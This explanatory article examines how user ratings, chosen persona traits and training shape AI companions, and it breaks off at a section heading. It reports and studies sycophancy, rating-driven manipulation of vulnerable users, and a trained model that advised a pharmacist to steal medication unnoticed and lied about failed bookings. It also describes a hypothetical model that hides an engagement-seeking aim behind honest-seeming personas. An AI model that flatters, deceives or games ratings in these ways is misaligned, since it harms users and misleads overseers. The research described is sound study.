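# Persona tuning and value drift in AI companions: how ratings and user-chosen traits change what a model says and does

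## AI companions, personas and four sets of values

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Some services, such as Replika and Character.AI, design chatbots for this role. Some users instead make a companion out of a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) describes people who assign the model a persona, supply it with memory and keep the relationship going themselves. A persona is a consistent pattern of behaviour that one could describe as a character, such as "warm" or "sycophantic". Other users form a relationship unintentionally with an assistant they were using for work, according to research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

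The developer trains an AI companion, the user may describe the character they want, and ratings from many users can feed into later training. The developer, the user and the raters do not always want the same thing, and the companion's description of itself may not match what any of them wants.

### How many people use one

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship run from 4% to about a third, largely because the surveys differ in their respondents and questions. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).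 A chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, shows that 4% used them specifically for companionship.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, counts 27% of US adult internet users as companion users, but its definition is very loose. It includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, ranging from romantic chat to entertainment. In Britain, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 20.2% had ever tried a companion platform, though nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

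The Elon survey is still useful for showing how a broad group of people use chatbots. In the previous six months, 83% of them had used ChatGPT and only 8% Character.AI. Some 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them, and 16% had customized its personality. So most of these users were talking to a general assistant with roughly the personality its developer gave it. Even so, 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much.

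### One reply, layer by layer

In an invented example, Mara has set her companion's personality to "completely loyal". She tells it that her colleague Tom deleted her slides before a client meeting, although she has already pasted in the file's version history, which shows that she overwrote the slides herself. The companion replies that Tom sabotaged her and that she should report him, and she gives the reply a thumbs-up.

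A language model takes in a stretch of text, called its context, and assigns probabilities to what could come next. If c is the context, y is the reply and θ is the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), the model draws its reply from the distribution p(y | c, θ). Whatever made the model more likely to side with Mara did so by changing θ or c.

Pre-training comes first and sets θ by training the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting text well requires modelling the people and characters in it, so the model can produce many personas, including flatterers and blunt friends. Later training, they say, selects and refines one of these, a character they call the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is.

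The next step is fine-tuning, further training that changes θ again. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. A company that wants a warm companion can include warm replies in its examples.

Reinforcement learning is the third stage. The model writes replies, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training shifts θ so that high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI combines several signals into its reward, including whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and is liked by users. The weighting of these signals matters a good deal when they favour different replies, as in Mara's case, where the correct reply is not the likeable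 one.

The weights now normally stay fixed until the next update, and everyone using that version of the model shares them, but the context differs from user to user. It usually starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator (the company or person running the service). Mara's chosen trait is typically added as a line of text too, within any limits the developer's rules set on customization. Stored memories and the conversation so far, including version history, follow.

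An AI system's memory is often not a neutral record. Feng and Shen's team read the code of twelve open-source projects and found that systems differ in whose claims they store. The assistant GAIA stores what the user said and excludes the model's own guesses. The companion app Miru also stores the model's impressions of the user. A Miru-style system could save "Mara's colleagues undermine her" after one bad evening and include it in the context of every later conversation, even if Mara never said or confirmed it.

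The user's thumbs-up is the last layer, and its effect depends on the product. A developer can turn ratings into a reward signal, which changes θ for every user. Ratings can also help choose between replies. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) says that after 2021, Replika used the language model GPT-3 to select the best-ranked responses from a dataset of user up-votes. An app can also write the user's reaction into memory, which changes c for that user alone.

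Changing a model's context can be faster than changing its weights. After a GPT-4o update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI first edited the system prompt, which took effect quickly, and then restored the previous model, which took about a day.

Much of a persona can depend on the model's context, as a fault in an agent called Paul shows. Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and began to refer to Paul as somebody else. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced the fault to the surrounding software, which sent the persona description only on the first turn of a session. The conversation history and the weights were intact.

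In the experiment that followed, each session had one to fifteen automated check-ins before a human message. None of the 20 sessions failed when the software sent the description on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it sent the description only once. In those 37 sessions, the agent treated Paul as a third party, did not recognise the channel it was on, or answered with an automated status code. Restoring the text made the agent act as Paul again in all ten sessions tested.

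This return from an assigned persona to the model's trained default is called reversion. Losing the text did not always cause it. In 20 sessions with a rich human exchange just beforehand, the agent never disowned Paul, so conversation can sustain a persona for a while. The study covers one model and one persona. The software's own system prompt stayed in place throughout, so it is hard to say how much of the "default" came from the weights alone.

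### Four sets of values, three ways to come apart

Intended values are those the developer sets out in its published rules and tries to train into the model. Suppose that for Mara's companion these include honesty. Imposed values are those the user asks for through traits, instructions, memories, corrections or ratings. Mara asked for complete loyalty. Stated values are those the companion says it holds, either when asked or when describing itself. When Mara once asked, it said that honesty mattered to it above all. Enacted values are those its replies and actions reflect in practice. On the evening in question, the companion favoured Mara's version of events over the evidence she had pasted in.

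The developer wanted the model to be honest, but the reply endorsed a falsehood, so one gap is between intended and enacted values. Value drift is the movement of enacted values away from intended ones, whether in training or in use. Here either the user or the reward could have moved the model, and the transcript alone isn't enough to tell which. A rough test is to delete "completely loyal" and the stored memories, then send the same messages again several times. If the endorsements stop, the context was responsible. If they continue, the cause is probably in the weights. The cause can also be a mixture of the two, since training may have left the model unusually ready to act on a trait like Mara's.

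Mara's companion was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Researchers often measure only part of this. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) counts a reply as sycophantic when it affirms a user's incorrect belief, which can be checked against an answer key. OpenAI uses the word more broadly, to include validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. No answer key covers those, so someone has to judge what would have been good for the user.

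Enacted values can also differ from imposed ones. If the companion instead told Mara, gently, that the version history points to her own save, it would be acting on the developer's value and apparently not on hers, because its trained default would still affect its answer despite the persona she chose. But loyalty is a vague instruction, and a loyal friend might well stop Mara from filing a complaint that would quickly collapse. Whether the enacted and imposed values differ here depends on what she meant by loyalty, which a one-line trait seldom makes clear.

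The remaining gap is between stated and enacted values. The companion described itself as honest and then endorsed a false accusation. Its self-description was another reply, drawn from the same distribution as the rest, and calling the mismatch hypocrisy would assume that it was a report on something. Marks and colleagues give examples of how false such descriptions can be. In one, a Claude model running a vending machine promised to deliver a customer's order by hand and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. The mismatch can also go the other way. Some of Fraile Navarro's agents kept chatting in an apparently normal way after losing the persona text, and when he asked who was talking, all ten identified themselves as Claude.

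### Two meanings of persona drift

Persona drift is movement away from a model's default or assigned persona during a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines it as progressive divergence from an assigned role, while *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines it as gradual movement away from the personality the provider specified. These definitions can conflict for a companion. If Mara's loyal confidant slowly turns back into an even-handed assistant over two hundred messages, that is drift under the first definition but not under the second, because the model is returning to the personality its provider specified.

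The proposed causes differ too. For assigned roles, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites Li and colleagues (2024), who saw significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and hypothesized that the system prompt loses influence as more text follows it.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the trained default persona in three open-weight models. They averaged each model's internal activations while it answered as itself, subtracted the average while it played other characters, and used the difference to measure how assistant-like the model was at a given moment. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end of this scale. Emotional disclosures from users and pressure to reflect on their own workings moved the models away from it, and both are common in conversations with companions. Lu and colleagues conclude that the training that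 follows pre-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default persona.

Those three models are modest by late-2026 standards. *ContextEcho* (2026) extends the finding to 23 frontier models from 10 organizations, though it used long coding sessions and transcripts that the tested models had not written.

Persona drift can happen without value drift. A companion that stops making jokes after an hour has drifted from its persona but may be as honest as before.

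### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows if a reward has a certain form, but not whether any company's reward has that form. Training experiments can isolate a cause, though companies may not train their products the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models on warmer replies and found 7.43 percentage points more errors on average, while three of the models, when retrained on "cold" replies, showed no such consistent decline. Prompt experiments can isolate the effect of the context with fewer resources, but they can't show what training would do to the weights. Behavioural tests cover only the situations their designers thought to include. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, despite making more errors elsewhere. Measurements of a model's internals can link a behaviour to a mechanism,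 though Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may mainly find the representations that are easiest to interpret. Reading code shows which rules a system contains, but Feng and colleagues, who used this method, did not run the systems. Company reports draw on ratings from real users, but the company chooses what to publish, and OpenAI could offer only an early assessment of which of several simultaneous changes had made its model sycophantic. Surveys and conversation logs describe use at scale but don't establish cause. Gallup, for example, could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI companions or the reverse. Randomized trials can establish cause, but usually only for a whole product. Zhao and colleagues had active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks and measured a small fall in loneliness, but this result is little guide to the effect of any particular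 persona.

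## Theory: what ratings select and why traits come in groups

When a developer trains a companion on users' ratings, the result depends on what the raters like, what the model was already likely to write, and how strongly the training pushes the model toward higher ratings. A standard formula combines these three factors, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

### The objective and its solution

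Training begins from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this round. In a context c, the reference model writes the reply y with probability p₀(y | c). A reward function r(c, y) scores each reply. The developer wants a new distribution, p(y | c), that earns high scores but stays close to the old one. The usual way to write that down is:

maximize E[r(c, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

The first term, E[r(c, y)], is the average reward of the new model's replies. The second is a penalty for moving away from the original model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ p₀), which is the average of log(p(y | c) / p₀(y | c)) over the new model's replies. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. β is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the new model closer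 to the original.

One distribution does best:

p*(y | c) = p₀(y | c) · exp(r(c, y) / β) / Z(c)

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z(c) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by adding a multiplier λ to the objective to keep the probabilities summing to one, differentiating with respect to the probability of one reply, and setting the result to zero. That gives r − β(log(p/p₀) + 1) + λ = 0, so log p equals log p₀ plus r/β plus a constant. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that this has the same form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution in physics.

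The formula multiplies the old odds of one reply over another by exp(difference in reward / β). One extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds by e⁴, or about 55, when β is 0.25, but by only about 2.7 when β is 1.

Real training only approximates this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. So the formula is a better guide to the direction in which ratings move a model than to the exact rates in any product.

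### A small group of gameable users

A gameable user is someone a chatbot can lead to give high ratings to replies that harm them. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable and that users sometimes bring the companion a harmful plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine. The reference model agrees with the plan 10% of the time and is candid the other 90%. Gameable users rate agreement 1 and candour 0, everyone else does the reverse, and β is 0.25.

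If nothing in the context separates gameable users from the rest, the model has to treat them alike. Agreement then earns 0.02 on average and candour earns 0.98. The weight on agreement is 0.1 × exp(0.08), or about 0.11, and the weight on candour is 0.9 × exp(3.92), or about 45. Agreement falls to about 0.2% for all users, so the majority's ratings protect the gameable minority.

If the context reveals which users are gameable, the weight on agreement for those users is 0.1 × e⁴, or about 5.5, against 0.9 for candour. The model then agrees with the harmful plan about 86% of the time with them, and still about 0.2% of the time with everyone else.

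An audit that compares only average agreement rates would miss this. The rate across all users is 0.02 × 86% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 1.9%, well below the reference model's 10%, so the auditor would record a large improvement. In a sample of 1,000 users with such plans, about 19 would get agreement, and about 17 of those would be among the 20 gameable users. A company choosing by average rating would also pick the model that singles people out, which scores 0.995, over the one that treats everyone alike, which scores 0.978.

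The example assumes a very good cue. A weaker cue would pick out a group in which only some users are gameable. On these numbers, agreement within that group would rise above the original 10% only if more than half of its users were gameable, and would become the usual reply only above about 77%. Since gameable users are 2% of the population, a single remark would have to be very informative to reach either threshold. A companion's memory of several months may reach them more easily, as may a chosen trait like Mara's "completely loyal", if the people who choose that trait also reward agreement. Researchers have used simulated users to test whether a model learns to use such cues.

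### From a slight preference to a habit

Most raters aren't gameable in this strong sense, but even a mild preference for agreement can shift a model. Developers often learn the reward by having raters choose between two replies. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one reply equal the difference between the two rewards. If raters choose the agreeable reply 60% of the time, its reward is about 0.41 higher than that of the candid one. With β at 0.25, that gap multiplies the odds of agreement by about five, so a model that agreed 10% of the time before tuning agrees 36% of the time afterward.

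Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general rule (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). At the optimum, agreement becomes more common exactly when, among the reference model's own replies, agreeing goes together with a high value of exp(r/β). For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, the change is

q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where q is the reference model's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over its agreeing and its candid replies. For the gameable users above this comes to 0.1 × 0.9 × (54.6 − 1) / 6.36, a rise of 76 points, which takes 10% to 86% as before.

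Because of the factor q(1 − q), there is little to amplify when a model is already certain of its answer, but it has to be very close to certain. With gameable users and β at 0.25, a starting rate of 1% still rises to 36%, while a rate of 0.01% rises only to 0.5%.

The other is that m₁ and m₀ are averages of an exponential, so rare replies with very high scores can dominate them. Suppose every candid reply earns 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing replies earn 0 and the tenth, which is very flattering, earns 2. Agreeing replies then earn less on average, at 0.2. Gentle training (β = 4) lowers their share from 10% to 9.5%, but hard training (β = 0.25) raises it to 82%. A developer who tested only gentle training would conclude that the reward was safe.

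These effects can occur without any change to the model's weights. A service can have the model write N candidate replies and send the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. If the model agrees with the user 10% of the time, at least one of 16 candidates will agree in 81% of cases, and the service will send a gameable user that reply.

Shapira and colleagues also measured learned rewards across several models and datasets. The rewards often favoured agreement, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level. This requires recognising which prompts contain a user's mistake, which is far easier for a wrong sum than for a grievance against a colleague.

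### When the user's preferences change

Over a long relationship, a companion's replies can change what the user likes, but the theory so far treats each user's tastes as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this change by extending the usual mathematics of sequential decisions, in which a system takes actions over time and collects rewards from a single function. The paper adds the person's state of mind, h, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each h has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one h to another.

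In their main example, Bob initially rates conspiracy material at −100. If the system shows it to him anyway, he becomes a believer and rates the next instalment at +100. If the system is scored by adding up Bob's ratings as he gives them, its total is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third, so its best policy over any run of three or more steps is to convert him. The original Bob would object to this and the converted Bob would approve, and no policy is best by both their standards.

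"Do what the user wants" therefore has several meanings. Carroll and colleagues compare eight and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in the views the user held then |
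| Natural shifts | Those the user would have held without the system | Gives up on helping the user beyond that point |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, provided the system leaves the course of their views unchanged | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | The user's about the next step only | Weaker system, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged | One outlook that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
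| ParetoUD | Every outlook the user could come to hold must rate the system at least as good as no system | Often only inaction passes |

Carroll and colleagues liken the standard method of training chatbots on human comparisons to the final-reward objective, because raters judge a reply after it has already influenced them. Flattering raters, sounding authoritative and hiding awkward information can all raise a reply's rating.

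Freezing the user's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, a developer learns a personal reward function from Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on that function encourages those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them by himself. The same objective can also push someone away from their starting point. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that serves this ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even if he objects once he is living that life.

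Shorter planning horizons help in Bob's case, where converting him brings a reward only after three steps, but they don't help with clickbait, which brings a reward immediately and reduces trust only later.

These toy examples assume that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. Carroll and colleagues reply that this strengthens their case, because the difficulty remains even with perfect information. Their definition of influence is more awkward to apply to companions, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. After a year of nightly conversations, the companion has helped to shape the Mara who gives it a thumbs-up, and nobody knows how her views of her colleagues would have developed without it.

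Influence isn't always bad. Carroll and colleagues show that the mathematics of Bob's case can also describe a case where the influence looks desirable, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which changes are legitimate.

### How agreement can mislead an ideal reasoner

The system in Bob's case changes him because it is rewarded for doing so. A chatbot can also lead someone into a false belief without any such plan, just by agreeing with one message at a time. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They use "delusional spiralling" to mean that users become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs over long conversations.

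Their user wants to know one yes-or-no fact, for instance whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she takes that side 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
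3. The chatbot reports one piece. With some probability, the sycophancy rate, it picks the claim that most supports the opinion she has just voiced, and invents it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the report was an honest random pick.

Each report in favour of the false answer multiplies the odds she gives it by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5, so one report raises her belief in it from 50% to 60%. If reports for the false answer outnumber those against it by twelve, her belief passes 99%, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates.

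Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of just 10%, and at 100%, half of the simulated users ended up convinced of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but fewer at every rate, so agreeing with users does harm beyond that of making up claims.

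One remedy they tested is to forbid the chatbot from inventing evidence. It can still choose which of two true pieces of evidence to report. When she voices the false opinion, a fully sycophantic but factual chatbot reports evidence for it whenever at least one piece supports it, which is 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. When she voices the true opinion, the sycophantic chatbot reports evidence for the false one only if both pieces support it, which is 16% of the time. Once her belief in the falsehood passes about 71%, she therefore voices it often enough that more than half of the true facts she hears support it. Three reports in a row favouring the falsehood at the start are enough to take her past that point. In the simulations, factual chatbots caused fewer spirals than inventing ones, but the number still rose with sycophancy.

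The second remedy is to warn the user. The informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports but not how often it does so, so she estimates that rate along with the fact itself. Spirals became much rarer with this remedy. They stayed significantly above the impartial baseline for sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%, then declined from 60% upwards, because flattery that frequent is easy to detect. Oddly, when the remedies were combined, the informed user was more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot limited to true reports than to one that could invent them. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to selective truth being harder to detect statistically.

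The first user is ideal only in how she reasons. She starts from the false premise that her source is impartial, and most of the dramatic results depend on that premise. The informed user has an accurate picture of her source, so she should be wrong only about once in every hundred times that she is 99% sure. Averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible, this caps her chance of a catastrophic spiral at about 1%. Chandra and colleagues argue that this small remaining risk matters because a small fraction of a billion users is still a lot of people.

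Actual users could do better or worse than either. Unlike the simulated user, they may have friends, newspapers or a doctor to consult, but they may also want to be right. Chandra and colleagues mention two reported cases in which users suspected that the chatbot was flattering them but kept spiralling.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their model, a user states a hypothesis and asks for more evidence. An honest source draws examples from the world, while a sycophantic one draws examples that the hypothesis would predict. They prove that sycophantic examples leave the average belief across many users unchanged, so if a fifth of users would have named a given hypothesis beforehand, a fifth still name it afterwards. But each user grows more confident in the hypothesis they stated.

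They tested this on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had three rounds with a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to discover the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. When the chatbot offered random even numbers, unrelated to the participant's guess, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% when it behaved as it does by default. When it was instructed to confirm the guess, 8.4% found the rule, and when it was instructed to contradict the guess, 14.1% did, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest benefit therefore came from evidence chosen without regard to the guess, and the case for deliberate contradiction is weaker.

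### One trait as evidence of a character

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues offers an explanation for why rewarding a companion for taking the user's side would change its behaviour on other subjects. The reward formula does not explain this, because it covers only the replies that training scores.

On their account, pre-training leaves the model with a probability distribution over the characters who might be speaking. Each training example then acts as evidence, raising the probability of characters who would probably have written that reply and lowering the probability of the others. The result is still a distribution, so instructions and conversation can shift it again during use.

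Bayes' rule gives the new probability of character k as P(k) × P(e | k), divided by the sum of the same product over all characters. P(k) is the prior probability of k, and P(e | k) is the chance that this character would produce the evidence e. Suppose a model starts with three candidate characters for the companion, and the training examples show the companion always taking the user's side. The numbers in this example are invented.

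| Character | Prior | Chance of always taking the user's side | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid friend | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 24% |
| Flatterer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 55% |
| Zealot | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 21% |

The flatterer's rise is expected. The zealot's share also roughly doubled, from 10% to 21%, although nobody trained for zealotry, and the zealot's other habits become more common as a result. If the candid friend would urge a user to cut off a doubting relative 1% of the time, the flatterer 5% and the zealot 50%, the overall chance of that advice rises from 6.7% to 13.3%, even with no training examples about relatives. Traits come in groups because the model has learned from human writing which ones tend to occur in the same character.

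This calculation is closely related to the earlier one about rewards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the penalized-reward optimum is a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. If the reference model is a mixture of the three characters, the reward is 1 for taking the user's side and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.25, the formula gives 27% for the candid friend, 53% for the flatterer and 20% for the zealot. As β shrinks, these figures approach the ones in the table. The persona selection model adds the claim that the shift carries over to situations that the training never scored.

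If training examples work as evidence, their context should matter as much as their content. Marks and colleagues contrast praising a child for bullying with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Similarly, a reply that takes the user's side reveals little about character if the prompt asked for a one-sided defence, because all three characters would write it. The reply is then almost equally likely under each character, so the priors barely change. Inoculation prompting uses this idea to limit emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. The idea suggests that rewarding a companion's loyal replies only where a user has asked for loyalty should change its default character less than rewarding them everywhere.

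Some of the evidence for this theory is hard to explain without it. Marks and colleagues cite a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and put the number of US states at 38. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so. If a company's published description of its companion ended up in the training data, it could shape the companion in a similar way.

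Studies of models' internals also support the claim that fine-tuning reuses what pre-training built. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could read emotional content from the activations of base models (those with pre-training only) as well as from those of their fine-tuned versions. Later training rearranged these representations but didn't create them. This is weaker support for the claim that characters govern what a companion does, because a model could represent emotions and still choose its replies in some other way.

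### How much the persona selection model leaves out

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, so they describe several competing views, which differ mainly on whether anything besides the Assistant has goals.

At one extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster, in which the underlying model has alien aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask it could take off. At the other extreme, the model is a neutral engine, like an operating system, that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the character inside it. Two other views put something human-like behind the Assistant. In one, the Assistant is a role that another persona plays, faithfully or otherwise. In the other, it is a character in a story that takes a bad turn, as when a decent person slowly becomes corrupt without having planned to.

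An intermediate picture, the "router", is the most relevant to companions. If a developer trains a model to keep users engaged, the model might learn several personas and switch between them when it estimates that the user is getting bored. The whole system would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas did. Each persona could truthfully deny wanting to keep the user talking, so asking the companion about its values would not reveal the problem.

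Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think that personas explain most of the behaviour. Fine-tuning may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, and reusing an existing character is a simpler way to fit the training data than building a new source of goals. They admit that the first reason is shaky. One study they cite found that models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes during later training, but another found that small models apparently learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour without personas, as it did in programs that taught themselves chess and Go. Using more of it to train models could therefore make personas a weaker explanation of their behaviour, although Marks and colleagues had not noticed this happening during 2025.

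One of their own experiments shows how hard the pictures are to tell apart. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it a task it prefers if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model, continuing the user's words, wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. So the trained model was not purely predicting text, even when writing the user's words. But either a shoggoth's own preferences or the Assistant's traits leaking into other characters would explain that result.

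Outside readers have responded to the account in different ways. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats the Assistant as a privileged persona because training gives it stable values and traits, but notes that an "evil" persona also recurs without anyone prompting for it. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum essay about artificial superintelligence, says the list of rival pictures reads like free association. Its larger objection is that a human-like character would not keep human-like values as it became superintelligent, because the model doesn't learn and grow as people do. That objection is weaker for a companion that only has to remain a decent friend at roughly its present level of ability.

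A more immediate weakness is that Bayes' rule needs priors and likelihoods, and so far people have mostly chosen them after seeing the result. If the companion in the table had become no more zealous than before, they could have explained that by giving zealots a lower likelihood. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) suggests testing the theory by measuring how much of a trained model's behaviour researchers can predict from the base model alone. If the persona selection model is right, they should be able to predict a lot of it. For a companion, researchers could use the base model to predict which other traits go with always taking a friend's side, record the prediction, and only then train for loyalty and see which traits appear.

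## Training experiments with rewards from simulated users

Under the reward formula, training on ratings should make a model more agreeable wherever raters prefer agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters do prefer it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the data Anthropic had collected to train its assistants, used GPT-4 to label how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply the rater had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but the effect was small, as no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

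Sharma and colleagues also tested Claude 2's preference model, which predicts raters' choices and supplies the reward, on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time.

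Optimizing replies against this preference model had mixed effects. Picking the best-scoring of up to 32 replies made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. The model was already sycophantic before this stage, so this reward can't be the only cause of its sycophancy.

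Later experiments better match the conditions of an AI companion. They train the model over many rounds on the users' own reactions, and the model has some information about the user it is talking to.

### Training on thumbs-up, round after round

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further to win thumbs-up from simulated users. Each round had four steps:

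1. The current model talks to a fresh batch of simulated users, each with a new opening situation.
2. Another language model takes the user's perspective and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest play no part in training.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely. The resulting model starts the next round.

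KTO suits this kind of data because it needs only individual replies labeled good or bad. Many other methods need two replies to the same message, which a company rarely gets from a thumbs-up button.

Repeated training rounds could have a large effect, because each round starts where the last one stopped. In the earlier example, the reward formula raised a harmful reply's rate from 0.01% to only 0.5%. If every further round multiplied the odds by the same factor, the rate would reach 23% after the second round and 94% after the third. KTO doesn't follow the formula this closely, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. That surprised Williams and colleagues, since the method can only reinforce replies that the model produces by chance.

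### What the model learned in four settings

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations across four settings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the users and raters in three of them. GPT-4o-mini simulated them in the fourth, the advice setting, because Llama was not realistic enough there.

| Setting | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to act on a problem such as gambling, theft or drug use | Approval | To encourage the act, sometimes with practical tips |
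| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, stall, or cast doubt on the plan |
| Advice on actions | The user is unsure about a harmful step, such as skipping medication | The user's good mood after taking the step | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Politics | The wording of a question gives away the user's ideology | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

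In the initial experiments, every user was gameable. Before training, the model behaved well apart from some bad advice on actions and a fair amount of agreement with users' political views. After training, the rate of harmful replies in therapy conversations reached 100% on the most dangerous topics. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a scratch-card addiction, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

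Some of this behaviour carried over to settings the model had not been trained on. A model trained only on advice about actions consistently lied about bookings. This fits the idea that training on one trait selects a character with other traits, but a simpler explanation is that both settings reward a model for leaving out bad news.

### Two users in a hundred

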